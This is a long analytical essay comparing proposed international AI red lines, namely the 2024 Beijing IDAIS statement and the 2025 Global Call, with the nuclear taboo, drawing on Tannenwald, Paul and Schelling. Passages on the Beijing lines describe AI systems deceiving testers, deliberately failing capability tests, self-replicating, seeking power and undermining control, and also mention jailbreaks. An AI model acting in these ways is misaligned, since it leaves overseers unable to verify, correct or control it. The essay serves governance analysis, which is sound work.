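# International AI red lines and the nuclear taboo: what the proposed prohibitions borrow and what they lack

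## The nuclear taboo and what makes a prohibition categorical

An AI red line is a limit that an AI system, or the person using it, must not cross under any circumstances. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have asked governments to agree on such limits internationally. The debate is mainly about two texts. Scientists signed the first, a statement, in Beijing in March 2024. The second is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organisers launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with a deadline of the end of 2026 for an agreement. Supporters of both want governments to forbid certain things outright, even if they could bring benefits.

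The best-known precedent for a worldwide rule of that kind is the nuclear taboo, the norm that treats any use of nuclear weapons as unthinkable, not merely disadvantageous. A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, with or without a law behind it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear states have fought many wars and lost some of them. Can governments put AI under the same kind of prohibition?

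Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but most are not about the nuclear taboo. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorts them under four headings: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The norm against use has no heading of its own. Hatz also lists the usual objections to the analogy: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, and people disagree about its risks. She replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. A comparison with the taboo can be useful in the same way, but only once it is clear what the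 taboo is and how it works. The scholars who have studied it most closely disagree about both.

### Taboo or tradition

The standard academic definition comes from the political scientist Nina Tannenwald. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) describes a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons. She defines the taboo as a belief about what is right, which helps to explain the record of non-use. She separates the belief from the record because a long run of non-use could also have resulted from fear of retaliation, a lack of good targets or luck. By "use" she means dropping or launching a weapon in any circumstances other than a test, and her argument covers first use only. It does not cover keeping an arsenal, threatening an enemy with it or building alliances around it.

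Tannenwald appeals to a belief because deterrence, the usual explanation, covers only some of the cases. Fear of a nuclear reply can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but not why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where the opponent had none. To test her account, she examined the American record of decisions on nuclear use. If only material factors counted, officials would argue about escalation, military usefulness and the number of bombs available. If a taboo was at work, they would also mention the taboo. Some might object that breaking it would outrage allies or the public, which she calls the instrumental form. Others might reason that "we just don't do things like this", which she calls the substantive form. She found that the instrumental form predominated in the early 1950s, and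 that refusal became more taken for granted in later decades.

She argues that the pattern makes no sense without the taboo, though she does not claim that the taboo explains all, or even most, of the record. She also argues that nuclear weapons came to carry a stigma, which makes those who use them outcasts. Her 2007 book on the subject keeps a qualification from the article, calling the taboo "not (yet) a fully robust prohibition" in a sentence quoted in The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*.

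In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul (2009) says why he thinks "taboo" is the wrong word. He compares nuclear use with incest and cannibalism, which people rarely discuss and communities punish severely. But governments discuss nuclear use quite openly. Most nuclear states announce circumstances in which they would resort to it, and Paul found no explicit ban on it in international law. He sees instead a tradition of non-use, a long-standing practice that states follow as an "accustomed obligation" and that contains an informal norm.

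Paul argues that the tradition grew out of knowledge of what the weapons do and concern about the damage that using them would do to a state's reputation. That knowledge began with Hiroshima and Nagasaki and deepened with the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s. Repetition then strengthened the tradition, since leaders refrained partly because their predecessors had. Paul gives moral feeling a role but makes reputation the primary cause. He also finds it ironic that the norms against chemical and biological weapons have been violated more often than the nuclear tradition, even though most nuclear states have made legal commitments against those weapons.

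Paul and Tannenwald disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Paul accepts that a moral norm has mingled with the calculation of reputation. Tannenwald accepts that the taboo often restrains leaders because they weigh the consequences of breaking it, and that in its early days it was not a taboo in the strict sense. They differ on whether moral norms or calculation matter more. Documents may never settle that, because an official who finds the bomb repugnant still has good reason to talk about consequences to colleagues who do not. For the general public, the evidence leans toward Paul's view, since the survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans.

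### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling asked a different question, which was how two enemies who cannot negotiate manage to keep to any limit at all. His answer rests on the focal point, an option that parties settle on without an agreement because it stands out to all of them. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes some informal experiments. In one, people had to meet a partner in New York City without being told where and without conferring. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another, two players each commanded a force on the same map and had to draw the line their troops would hold, knowing that mismatched lines meant a clash. Most drew it along the river. Among those who drew it elsewhere, only one of 56 possible pairings matched.

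A focal point has to be the only one of its kind as well as conspicuous. One of Schelling's maps showed several crossroads but just one house. Eleven players went to the house and met there, while the other four each went to a different crossroads and met nobody.

Schelling's worked example is poison gas in the Second World War. Each side could hold back gas on condition that the other did, but the two sides could not negotiate terms. A rule that allowed some gas would have to settle how much, where, and against whom. It might allow gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Schelling grants that several of these rules make sense, and that some might have been more even-handed in their effect on the war than a complete ban. But there are so many possible rules that each side can only guess which one the other has in mind, and one failed guess may spoil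 the chance of any limit. "No gas" is simple, there is no other rule like it, and each side can be fairly sure that the other has thought of it too.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied the argument to nuclear weapons. "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" he asked, in a passage that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints. If one bridge is important enough to justify a bomb, the next target will be almost as important. Once the parties have found a limit, they keep to it largely because they fear having none. A government that breaks the limit cannot count on finding a new one in time, so Schelling thought one or both sides might accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the existing one.

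The line does not have to follow a physical difference. When Schelling wrote, engineers were already building nuclear weapons small enough to pass for artillery, and he conceded that their technical characteristics no longer set them apart from conventional weapons. The distinction was "psychic, perceptual, legalistic, or symbolic", and its authority came from what each side expected of the other. He proposed a test in which people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if all their answers agree. He predicted that anyone who wrote something more complicated than a simple, all-or-none limit would match few others or none. He did not think the test could prove which limits would last, but it offers a way to check whether a limit is simple, and it would work as well on a proposed limit for AI.

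Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, objects that focal points are not natural, because what stands out depends on culture, politics and who is looking. In the 1950s senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. An international protest movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb played a large part in drawing the line that Schelling found so obvious, over the open resistance of the US government. Schelling could accept much of this, since he too held that governments strengthen or erode the distinction by how they talk and act. The objection still matters for designing a new prohibition, because simple wording helps people converge on a line they already recognise, and somebody has to bring about that recognition first.

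### Pricing an act and ruling it out

A little notation separates a costly act from a forbidden one. Let *b* be the benefit that an actor expects from some act and *c* the cost. A cost-benefit actor does the act whenever

*b* > *c*.

For nuclear weapons, it helps to split the cost into two parts, *c* = *m* + *r*, where *m* is the material costs, such as retaliation, escalation and using up scarce bombs, and *r* is the disgrace that follows and the damage to the tradition.

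A categorical prohibition excludes an act whatever its expected benefit. The actor chooses the best of the remaining options without weighing the benefit of the forbidden one.

Suppose the benefit *b* is 5 and the costs *m* and *r* are 4 each. The cost-benefit actor refrains because 5 is less than 8. The actor who follows a categorical rule also refrains, so an onlooker cannot tell them apart. If *b* rises to 12, only the cost-benefit actor goes ahead. Eighty years without nuclear use are therefore weak evidence of a categorical rule, unless the benefit exceeded the total cost at some point. This is why Tannenwald studies cases in which the opponent could not retaliate in kind, which makes *m* smaller, and why she pays close attention to how officials argued.

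In these terms, Paul's tradition and the instrumental form of the taboo are both mainly a large *r*. Only the substantive form takes *x* off the list. Schelling's reasoning about limits is also mostly about costs, because whoever breaks a limit loses its benefits and may not get another. But he also noticed people who weren't weighing costs at all. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled a proposal from the 1970s to generate clean electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected it unanimously and, as far as he could see, without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to need stating.

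Someone who cares about consequences can have good reason to adopt a rule that ignores them, because an actor who estimates *c* under temptation will tend to estimate it low. Schelling mentions the analogy of a recovering alcoholic and "one little drink". A single drink might do no harm, but the person judging whether it will is the person who wants it. George Quester, whom Paul quotes, defines a taboo as a ban that is "not subjected continuously to a rational balancing of costs and benefits". The word "continuously" leaves room for a balancing at the start.

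If *b* can grow without limit, keeping the rule will sometimes be the worse choice, and anyone who defends a categorical prohibition has to accept those cases in advance. Tannenwald identifies another drawback, which is that a sharp line draws attention to what it forbids and may shield what it permits. The United States kept to the nuclear taboo in Vietnam while dropping conventional bombs equivalent in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshimas.

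### Seven features to look for

These accounts provide a checklist for comparing any proposed AI prohibition with the nuclear one. Because the checklist rests largely on a single case, it cannot show which features made the nuclear taboo effective, and a prohibition that lacks one of them might still succeed. The word "inference" marks where an entry goes beyond what Schelling, Tannenwald and Paul wrote.

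1. A line with no degrees. This is Schelling's central point, and Tannenwald likewise calls the taboo a "bright line" norm: whoever crosses from non-use to use is at once in a new world. The line has to be all-or-none in people's minds, whether or not it matches a break in the technology.

2. A breach everyone can see. Schelling wanted a limit whose breach is "an overt and dramatic act". He had little need to ask how anyone would detect it, because nobody can hide a nuclear attack. It is an inference that a ban on something easier to conceal would need inspectors or instruments to make up for this.

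3. A prohibited act separate from possession of the means. Tannenwald documents the separation: the taboo leaves nuclear states free to own the weapons and prepare to use them. She counts this among the ways in which it is unlike other taboos, and does not present it as a strength. That it made the taboo cheaper to keep is an inference, though Schelling comes close to it when he observes that states have used their nuclear weapons, successfully, for influence.

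4. A remembered horror. Paul traces the tradition back to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Schelling quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg on the "sanctification of Hiroshima". Tannenwald adds a necessary correction. In 1945 the bomb carried no special stigma, and after the war 80 per cent of Americans surveyed supported its use on Japan. The event did not produce the revulsion by itself; people had to come to remember it in a certain way.

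5. Few actors, all of them states. This is an inference, since none of the three makes it a condition. Paul's study covers eight nuclear states. Schelling grows noticeably less sure of the taboo when he turns to new possessors and to terrorists, although he hopes that even terrorists would find a bomb more useful as a threat. The feature concerns only those who are able to break the rule. The people who built it, as Tannenwald shows, were far more numerous and included protesters and governments with no bomb at all.

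6. Punishment or disgrace for a breach. All three support this. Paul puts the loss of reputation at the centre of his explanation, and Tannenwald includes the expectation of awful or uncertain consequences among the marks of a taboo. Schelling valued the treaty banning nuclear tests chiefly because ratification by nearly 200 nations would help to brand any later user as a violator of "the legacy of Hiroshima". The sanction they have in mind is mostly informal, a matter of how other governments and publics would react.

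7. Restraint even when breaking the rule would pay. Tannenwald argues for this most directly. Schelling builds it into his description of the tradition, as an expectation of non-use "even in spite of tactical advantages". "Pay" is ambiguous, however. On a weak reading the act is worth its material costs and disgrace tips the balance, so that *b* is greater than *m* but less than *m* + *r*. Paul's evidence supports that much. On a strong reading *b* exceeds *m* + *r* and the actor still refrains. Only the strong reading describes a categorical prohibition, and a rule can have every other feature on this list and still be no more than expensive to break.

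## What the 2024 Beijing statement and the 2025 Global Call say

The Beijing statement lists five red lines in about 600 words. The Global Call is about a third as long and doesn't list any. Its organisers put their definitions, examples and plans for a treaty on a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ), which they have expanded since the launch.

### The Beijing meeting

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, according to the series' own record, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

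Twenty-four people signed the Beijing statement, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. They included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Other signatories were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who works on AI governance. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, also signed, though neither had voiced major concern about frontier AI before. Concordia AI adds that their signatures did not commit the two companies to any concrete safety measures. On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

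The 2024 Beijing statement opens with the dangers of AI and then turns to the Cold War, when, its signatories write, "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". They want similar coordination on AI, with red lines as a way to achieve it, and they expect governments to negotiate an agreement. Schelling drew a different lesson from the same period, since the limits that interested him held between enemies who could not negotiate.

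### Five lines and their qualifiers

A rule about AI can forbid an ability, an action or an effect, and the Beijing signatories used all three forms. For example, a developer breaks the rule "no AI system should be able to pick locks" by building one that can, even if it never touches a lock. The rule "no AI system should pick locks" forbids only the action. Whether a system breaks the rule "no AI system should make burglary much easier" depends on what burglars achieve with its help.

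The Beijing statement prohibits any AI system from being "able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems of similar or greater abilities, so the prohibition covers recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. The qualifier sets a condition rather than a degree, and it is stricter than it looks because it requires both approval and assistance. A system that could copy itself with permission but without help would still cross the line, so people would have to do some of the work every time.

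It is less clear how much of the work a person must do. A reader raised this problem about a similar line in the comments on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the LessWrong post announcing the Global Call. AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, and the reader pointed out that a person who rubber-stamps the system's decisions might not slow things down much. Whether a model can copy itself also depends on where it runs. A model that could do so across an open network may be unable to on an isolated machine, so a developer might try to satisfy this line by isolating the model as well as by training it.

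The power-seeking line is the only one about an action: no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". Its scope depends on what "unduly" means. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a blog post on the OECD's AI site that accompanied the launch of the Global Call, uses this line as its example of one that is hard to define. It is unclear whether the line covers giving a persuasive answer, or acquiring more computing power for a harmless purpose that the user chose. The post suggests forbidding any action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Testers could do more with that wording, but "substantially" is also a matter of degree.

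The signatories define their red line on weapons of mass destruction by an AI system's effect. No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design such weapons, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Whether a system does so depends on who is using it, because a model that greatly helps a novice may be no help to a state laboratory. "Substantially" also needs a baseline, such as what the same person could do with a search engine, but the signatories do not give one. On a plain reading, the line also allows a developer to have such a model as long as nobody dangerous can use it, because a model its owner keeps locked away does not increase anyone else's ability.

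The red line on cyberattacks again prohibits an ability. No system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses" or comparable harm. Both "autonomously" and "serious" are open to dispute. A system that needs a person to choose the target may or may not count as autonomous, and the wording doesn't specify how much money must be lost for the losses to be serious.

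The deception line is narrower than its heading. It forbids an ability to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able the system is to cross the other four lines, but it does not forbid lying to users or lying in general. Its purpose is to protect those four lines. Suppose testers set a model the task of copying itself to another computer, and it fails. The failure shows that the model is unable to do it only if the model was trying. A model that recognises the test and fails on purpose gives the same result as a harmless one, which makes any licence or audit that relies on the test worthless. Outsiders would then be unable to verify that a party is keeping to any of the lines.

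The deception line has the same weakness, since a system with this ability would fool the people testing for it. Because the line includes the word "consistently", a system that misled its testers only now and then would not break the rule, although one success at the right moment might be enough to cause harm.

Three of the five lines therefore forbid abilities, and only the replication line comes close to the simplicity of "no gas". Even the replication line depends on what counts as improvement. The organisers' announcement describes all five as prohibitions on *developing* such systems, which is the broadest reading. The signatories also called their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it. That makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but Schelling argued that a limit holds because there is no other like it.

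### Registration, market access and the burden of proof

Under the signatories' enforcement plan, governments would first require developers in their own countries to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, which the signatories do not specify. Through registration, officials would learn what the most advanced systems in their country are and gain the means to stop a dangerous one from spreading or running. National regulators would then align their rules with a global standard. International auditors would determine whether a country's rules met that standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

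The main penalty in this plan is thus commercial. In the earlier notation, it adds to *m*, the material costs of a forbidden act, but adds little to *r*, the disgrace. It would affect a company that sells its models abroad, but might not affect a military laboratory that sells nothing.

Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories suggest rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The OECD.ai post supports this requirement, but says that developers probably cannot prove that many current systems built on large language models will stay within a red line. In that case, the post says, the developers must go back to the drawing board. Read literally, the plan would hold back much of what AI companies already sell.

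The signatories also want developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Concordia AI reported that later the same month one signatory, Zhang Hongjiang, publicly supported a lower minimum of 10 or 15 per cent.

### From red lines towards thresholds

Participants at the next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, kept the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability that indicate a model may cross or come close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis meant to convince scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or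 deployment. The participants also wanted monitoring after release, an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together, and money for research into ways of checking the claims of developers and other states. They acknowledged that scientists still needed to build more consensus on the red lines themselves.

The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception. Hinton, Bengio and Yao were among those who signed what Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls the "Shanghai Consensus". They asked for global red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate standards and checking, and research on systems that are safe by design. Most of the Beijing red lines concern abilities, but the Shanghai ones concern behaviour, described in the series' own summary as "actions AI must never take". The scientists also no longer treated the danger as mainly a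 future one, writing that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

The fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, moved further from the original idea. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang all signed again, but the text that Tsinghua University published does not contain the words "red line" (*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). The signatories ask for capability thresholds in cyber offence that would trigger testing and a delayed release. The delays are "not necessarily permanent", and defenders would get early access once their identity and purpose had been checked.

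Yet the same text describes frontier systems that carry out attacks which once took specialists weeks, and that find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. This comes close to what the Beijing red line on cyberattacks was meant to rule out, but the London signatories do not mention that line. On cyberattacks, several of the people who had asked for a prohibition were now asking for a careful release schedule. This does not show that they had given up on prohibitions, because the London meeting dealt with misuse by criminals and terrorists, and its statement still ends with a warning about loss of control.

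### A call that names no line

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' FAQ suggests a timetable in which negotiations would only be starting at about that time. Either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a joint statement to start negotiations on a treaty.

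Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations backed the Call, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that only two of the nine had been heads of state.

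By July 2026 the campaign's website listed more than 300 individuals, more than 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers. It also listed 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, which is not directly comparable with the earlier ten because that count covered only one of the prizes. At least ten of the Beijing signatories also signed the Call, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue Lan. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals.

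The organisers left some content out to get this breadth of support. One of them, answering readers of the LessWrong post, said the Call never mentions extinction because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. The text refers instead to losing "meaningful human control". Another reader asked why the examples include no line against superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The organiser replied that a line on self-improvement was meant to cover the systems that would come before superintelligence.

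The FAQ states that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them in later talks. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons and someone who cares only about self-replicating software can therefore sign the same text. The signatures are good evidence that many prominent people want red lines, but not that they agree on which ones.

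The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently in six workshops across five countries: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. This is some evidence of agreement on the subjects, though "independently" is a strong word for workshops that one campaign convened. Schelling's proposed test would also require participants to write down the same *limit*, and two people who both write "cyberattacks" may have very different limits in mind.

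### Uses and behaviours

The FAQ defines red lines in categorical terms, as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The organisers divide them into lines on uses, which bind people and organisations, and lines on behaviours, which concern what the AI system itself does. A World Economic Forum (2025) article had made the same division six months before the launch.

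The OECD.ai post uses surveillance to illustrate the difference between a line on use and a line on behaviour. Under a line on use, a system can be capable of watching a public street, but nobody may deploy it for mass surveillance. Under a line on behaviour, the system must be unable to carry out such surveillance "by design", even when it would help with a user's legitimate request.

In practice, "unable" may mean only "trained to refuse". The same post gives another example, a system that refuses every request for help with biological weapons. Such a system may still have the knowledge, and the post warns of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a system's safeguards. It also says that the system will never give detailed help to an "unauthorised" user, which suggests that an authorised user might receive it.

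Ten examples follow in the FAQ. The six on uses would prohibit:

- handing nuclear launch authority, or critical decisions in nuclear command and control, to AI
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that pass for human without disclosing that they are AI
- AI-generated child sexual abuse material and manipulative interactions with minors
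- persuasion beyond the level of human experts to manipulate large populations

The other four, on behaviours, deal with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can switch off.

A rule can include a condition without becoming less categorical. In "No weapon may kill without meaningful human control", the condition describes the forbidden act more exactly, and a government could comply without weighing any benefits. Words of degree weaken a rule more, and several of the examples contain them. On replication, the organisers follow the Beijing statement but limit the ban on self-improvement to systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation. They also drop the requirement of human assistance, so authorisation alone would be enough. One of their examples of a forbidden cyber capability is discovering and exploiting unknown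 flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces" repairs, so whether a system breaks the rule depends on how fast the defenders work.

The cyber example also differs from the Beijing line, which forbids the ability itself. The Global Call's organisers would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of systems that have it, which seems to leave a company or government free to build one and keep it under guard.

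The organisers also do not clearly separate a prohibition from a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer must add stated safeguards or stop. They say that companies' safety frameworks have begun to implement red lines on behaviour, and cite OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until its safeguards meet a set standard. That halt ends when the safeguards are ready, so it does not forbid anything "under any circumstances". The Call itself refers to holding AI providers to "shared thresholds".

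The FAQ proposes three pillars for a future treaty: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent oversight body. National governments would license advanced systems and punish violations. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, could check compliance across borders. The Beijing signatories also proposed agreements and institutions, but they did not say what a treaty should contain.

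### Nuclear treaties, but no nuclear taboo

Neither text mentions the nuclear taboo. The Beijing statement's only sentence about thermonuclear catastrophe credits coordination with averting it. The Global Call does not mention nuclear weapons. Its FAQ mentions them only in citing treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the understanding between the United States and China that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The FAQ does not list as a precedent the eighty years in which no state has used a nuclear weapon.

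Supporters of AI red lines who want a nuclear comparison tend to choose nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. The OECD.ai article likens red lines on behaviour to the safeguards that prevent reactor meltdowns, and takes its burden of proof from nuclear licensing. The London signatories warn of an AI equivalent of Chernobyl. Xue Lan has preferred a comparison with civil aviation. These comparisons all come from safety engineering, in which an operator tries to prevent an accident that nobody wants, whereas the nuclear taboo concerns an act that a government might want very much to carry out.

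The organisers mostly cite treaties as precedents. At the launch, their FAQ listed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the UN declaration on human cloning and the High Seas Treaty. They later added the conventions against chemical weapons and landmines and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. One reader of the launch post objected that the Biological Weapons Convention had no verification and that the Soviet Union had secretly violated it. The organiser agreed that this was a difficulty and said it was why the Call insists on verification and enforcement.

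The weapons treaties on this list all restrict having a weapon, and all but the Non-Proliferation Treaty also restrict using it. The organisers do not point out this shared restriction on possession, which makes the treaties a closer match than the taboo for a proposal to keep certain abilities out of AI systems.

### Having a capability and using it

The nuclear taboo forbids the use of nuclear weapons but not their possession. The Beijing statement differs most from the taboo in saying that no AI system should be "able to" do certain things, because anyone who has a system with such an ability has already broken the rule, even if the ability is never used.

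Those who follow a ban on a capability give up all its benefits, including those that a ban on one use would let them keep. A system that can break into a power grid can also find the grid's weak points before an attacker does, which is why the London signatories want defenders to have early access to such systems. In the earlier notation, the benefit *b* grows because it includes all the legitimate uses. The disgrace *r* probably shrinks, since a company whose model could do harm but has done none does not look much like an outcast.

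Another difference is that somebody has to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and the taboo works on that decision. An AI system may instead cross a red line during training, by acquiring a forbidden ability that nobody chose to give it, and its developers may find out later or not at all. Fear of disgrace can make them more careful, but it cannot make them refrain from something they do not know they are doing.

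The argument for banning the capability anyway is that an AI system, unlike a bomb in a silo, might act by itself. If it can copy itself, improve itself and mislead the people who test it, it may cause harm even if its owner never chooses to use it. This reasoning fits the red lines on replication and deception, where the danger comes from the system. It fits those on cyberattacks and weapons less well, at least where the danger is that a person will misuse the system, because guards and access controls can then restrict how an existing system is used. Those controls cannot prevent misuse once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them.

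The rules would also have to bind many parties besides the few states that own nuclear weapons. Governments would adopt AI red lines, but developers, most of them private companies, would have to follow them. Only a few developers can currently build frontier models, so a ban on frontier capabilities might apply to only those few. Red lines on uses, such as the one against impersonation, would apply to far more people, since anyone with access to a chatbot could break them.

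The table sets both texts against three items from the checklist of features of the nuclear taboo.

| Feature of the nuclear taboo | Beijing statement | Global Call, with its FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A line with no degrees | Mostly absent. Replication comes closest; the other lines turn on "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". | Undecided, since the Call adopts no line. Among the examples, the ban on AI launch authority is close to all-or-none; the one on mass persuasion is not. |
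| 3. A prohibited act separate from possession of the means | Absent for replication, cyberattacks and deception. Present for power seeking, and for weapons if the owner keeps the model locked away. | Present for uses. Mixed for behaviours: absent for self-replication, apparently present for cyberattacks. |
| 5. Few actors, all of them states | Absent. States would enforce the lines, and developers would have to keep them. | Absent. The lines would bind developers and, for uses, anyone who operates an AI system. |

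## The case for absolute prohibitions, and the dispute over what to prohibit

Most of the abilities that the Beijing signatories and the organisers of the Global Call want to restrict also have good uses, which a government would give up by forbidding those abilities outright. Supporters of red lines have to explain why it should do that instead of weighing each case, and their explanation begins with diplomacy.

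### What rivals can agree on

In their FAQ, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Governments that compete over trade and military power still share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. Russell (2023) made the same case to the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, arguing that every state wants AI to stay under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and ozone-damaging chemicals. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, goes further in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), arguing that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control, because it would strip every state of its sovereignty.

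This argument works well for loss of control, which also harms the state that builds the system. It is weaker for cyberattacks or mass surveillance, where one state may gain from another's loss.

Even developers who sincerely want nobody to build superintelligence may still try to build it themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes AI developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. A shared interest makes a ban worth negotiating, but the parties still need a way to trust each other.

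### Penalties that come too late

Most laws work by punishing people after they break them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that fines, liability and criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". A penalty deters only if someone will still be able to impose it. In the press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that people have often learned to handle powerful technologies by making mistakes, but may not get the chance with AI.

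Browne compares warnings about superintelligence with some scientists' worry, before the first nuclear test in 1945, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. The scientists who now warn about superintelligence can offer no such reassurance, he writes, because they know of no way to control it. Scher and colleagues write that many experts estimate the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

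All this supports checking systems in advance, but not yet a flat prohibition. Nuclear regulators also demand proof in advance, and they still license reactors. The 10 per cent argument is itself a cost-benefit argument. It rests on the claim that the cost *c*, in the earlier notation, is so large that no benefit *b* could exceed it. Someone who accepted it by weighing costs and benefits would reconsider if the estimate fell to one in a billion. To justify a rule that ignores benefits, supporters need a reason to distrust that weighing.

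### Fifty small risks

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety and is a lead organiser of the Global Call, fears that developers will "boil the frog", reaching superintelligence gradually without ever coming to an obvious place to stop.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that developers release 50 models, and that each release adds an independent 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. A regulator judges each release on its merits and accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent for the sake of the benefits, so all 50 go ahead. The chance of getting through one release safely is 0.995, and the chance of getting through all of them is 0.995 multiplied by itself 50 times. The total chance of catastrophe is therefore

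1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 0.22,

or about 22 per cent. The regulator would have refused a risk that large if anyone had asked for it all at once.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. If the danger instead comes from a single unknown fact about the training method, which is the same for every model, then all later releases are safe if the first one is. The total risk then stays at 0.5 per cent however many releases there are. The calculation also assumes that developers learn nothing that makes later models safer, and that no model helps to protect people against the others.

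The risk could also grow as models become more capable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is 0.1 per cent for the first release and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time, reaching 5 per cent for the fiftieth. A regulator who kept to the 1 per cent limit would refuse the eleventh release. But each release is only slightly riskier than the one before it, and if the regulator's tolerance rises with the risk, all 50 go ahead.

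A flat rule stops the series at a fixed point, and the table gives the total risk for different stopping points.

| Last release allowed | Total risk if each release adds 0.5% | Total risk if the added risk rises from 0.1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 5% | 5% |
| 25th | 12% | 28% |
| 40th | 18% | 56% |
| 50th (no line) | 22% | 73% |

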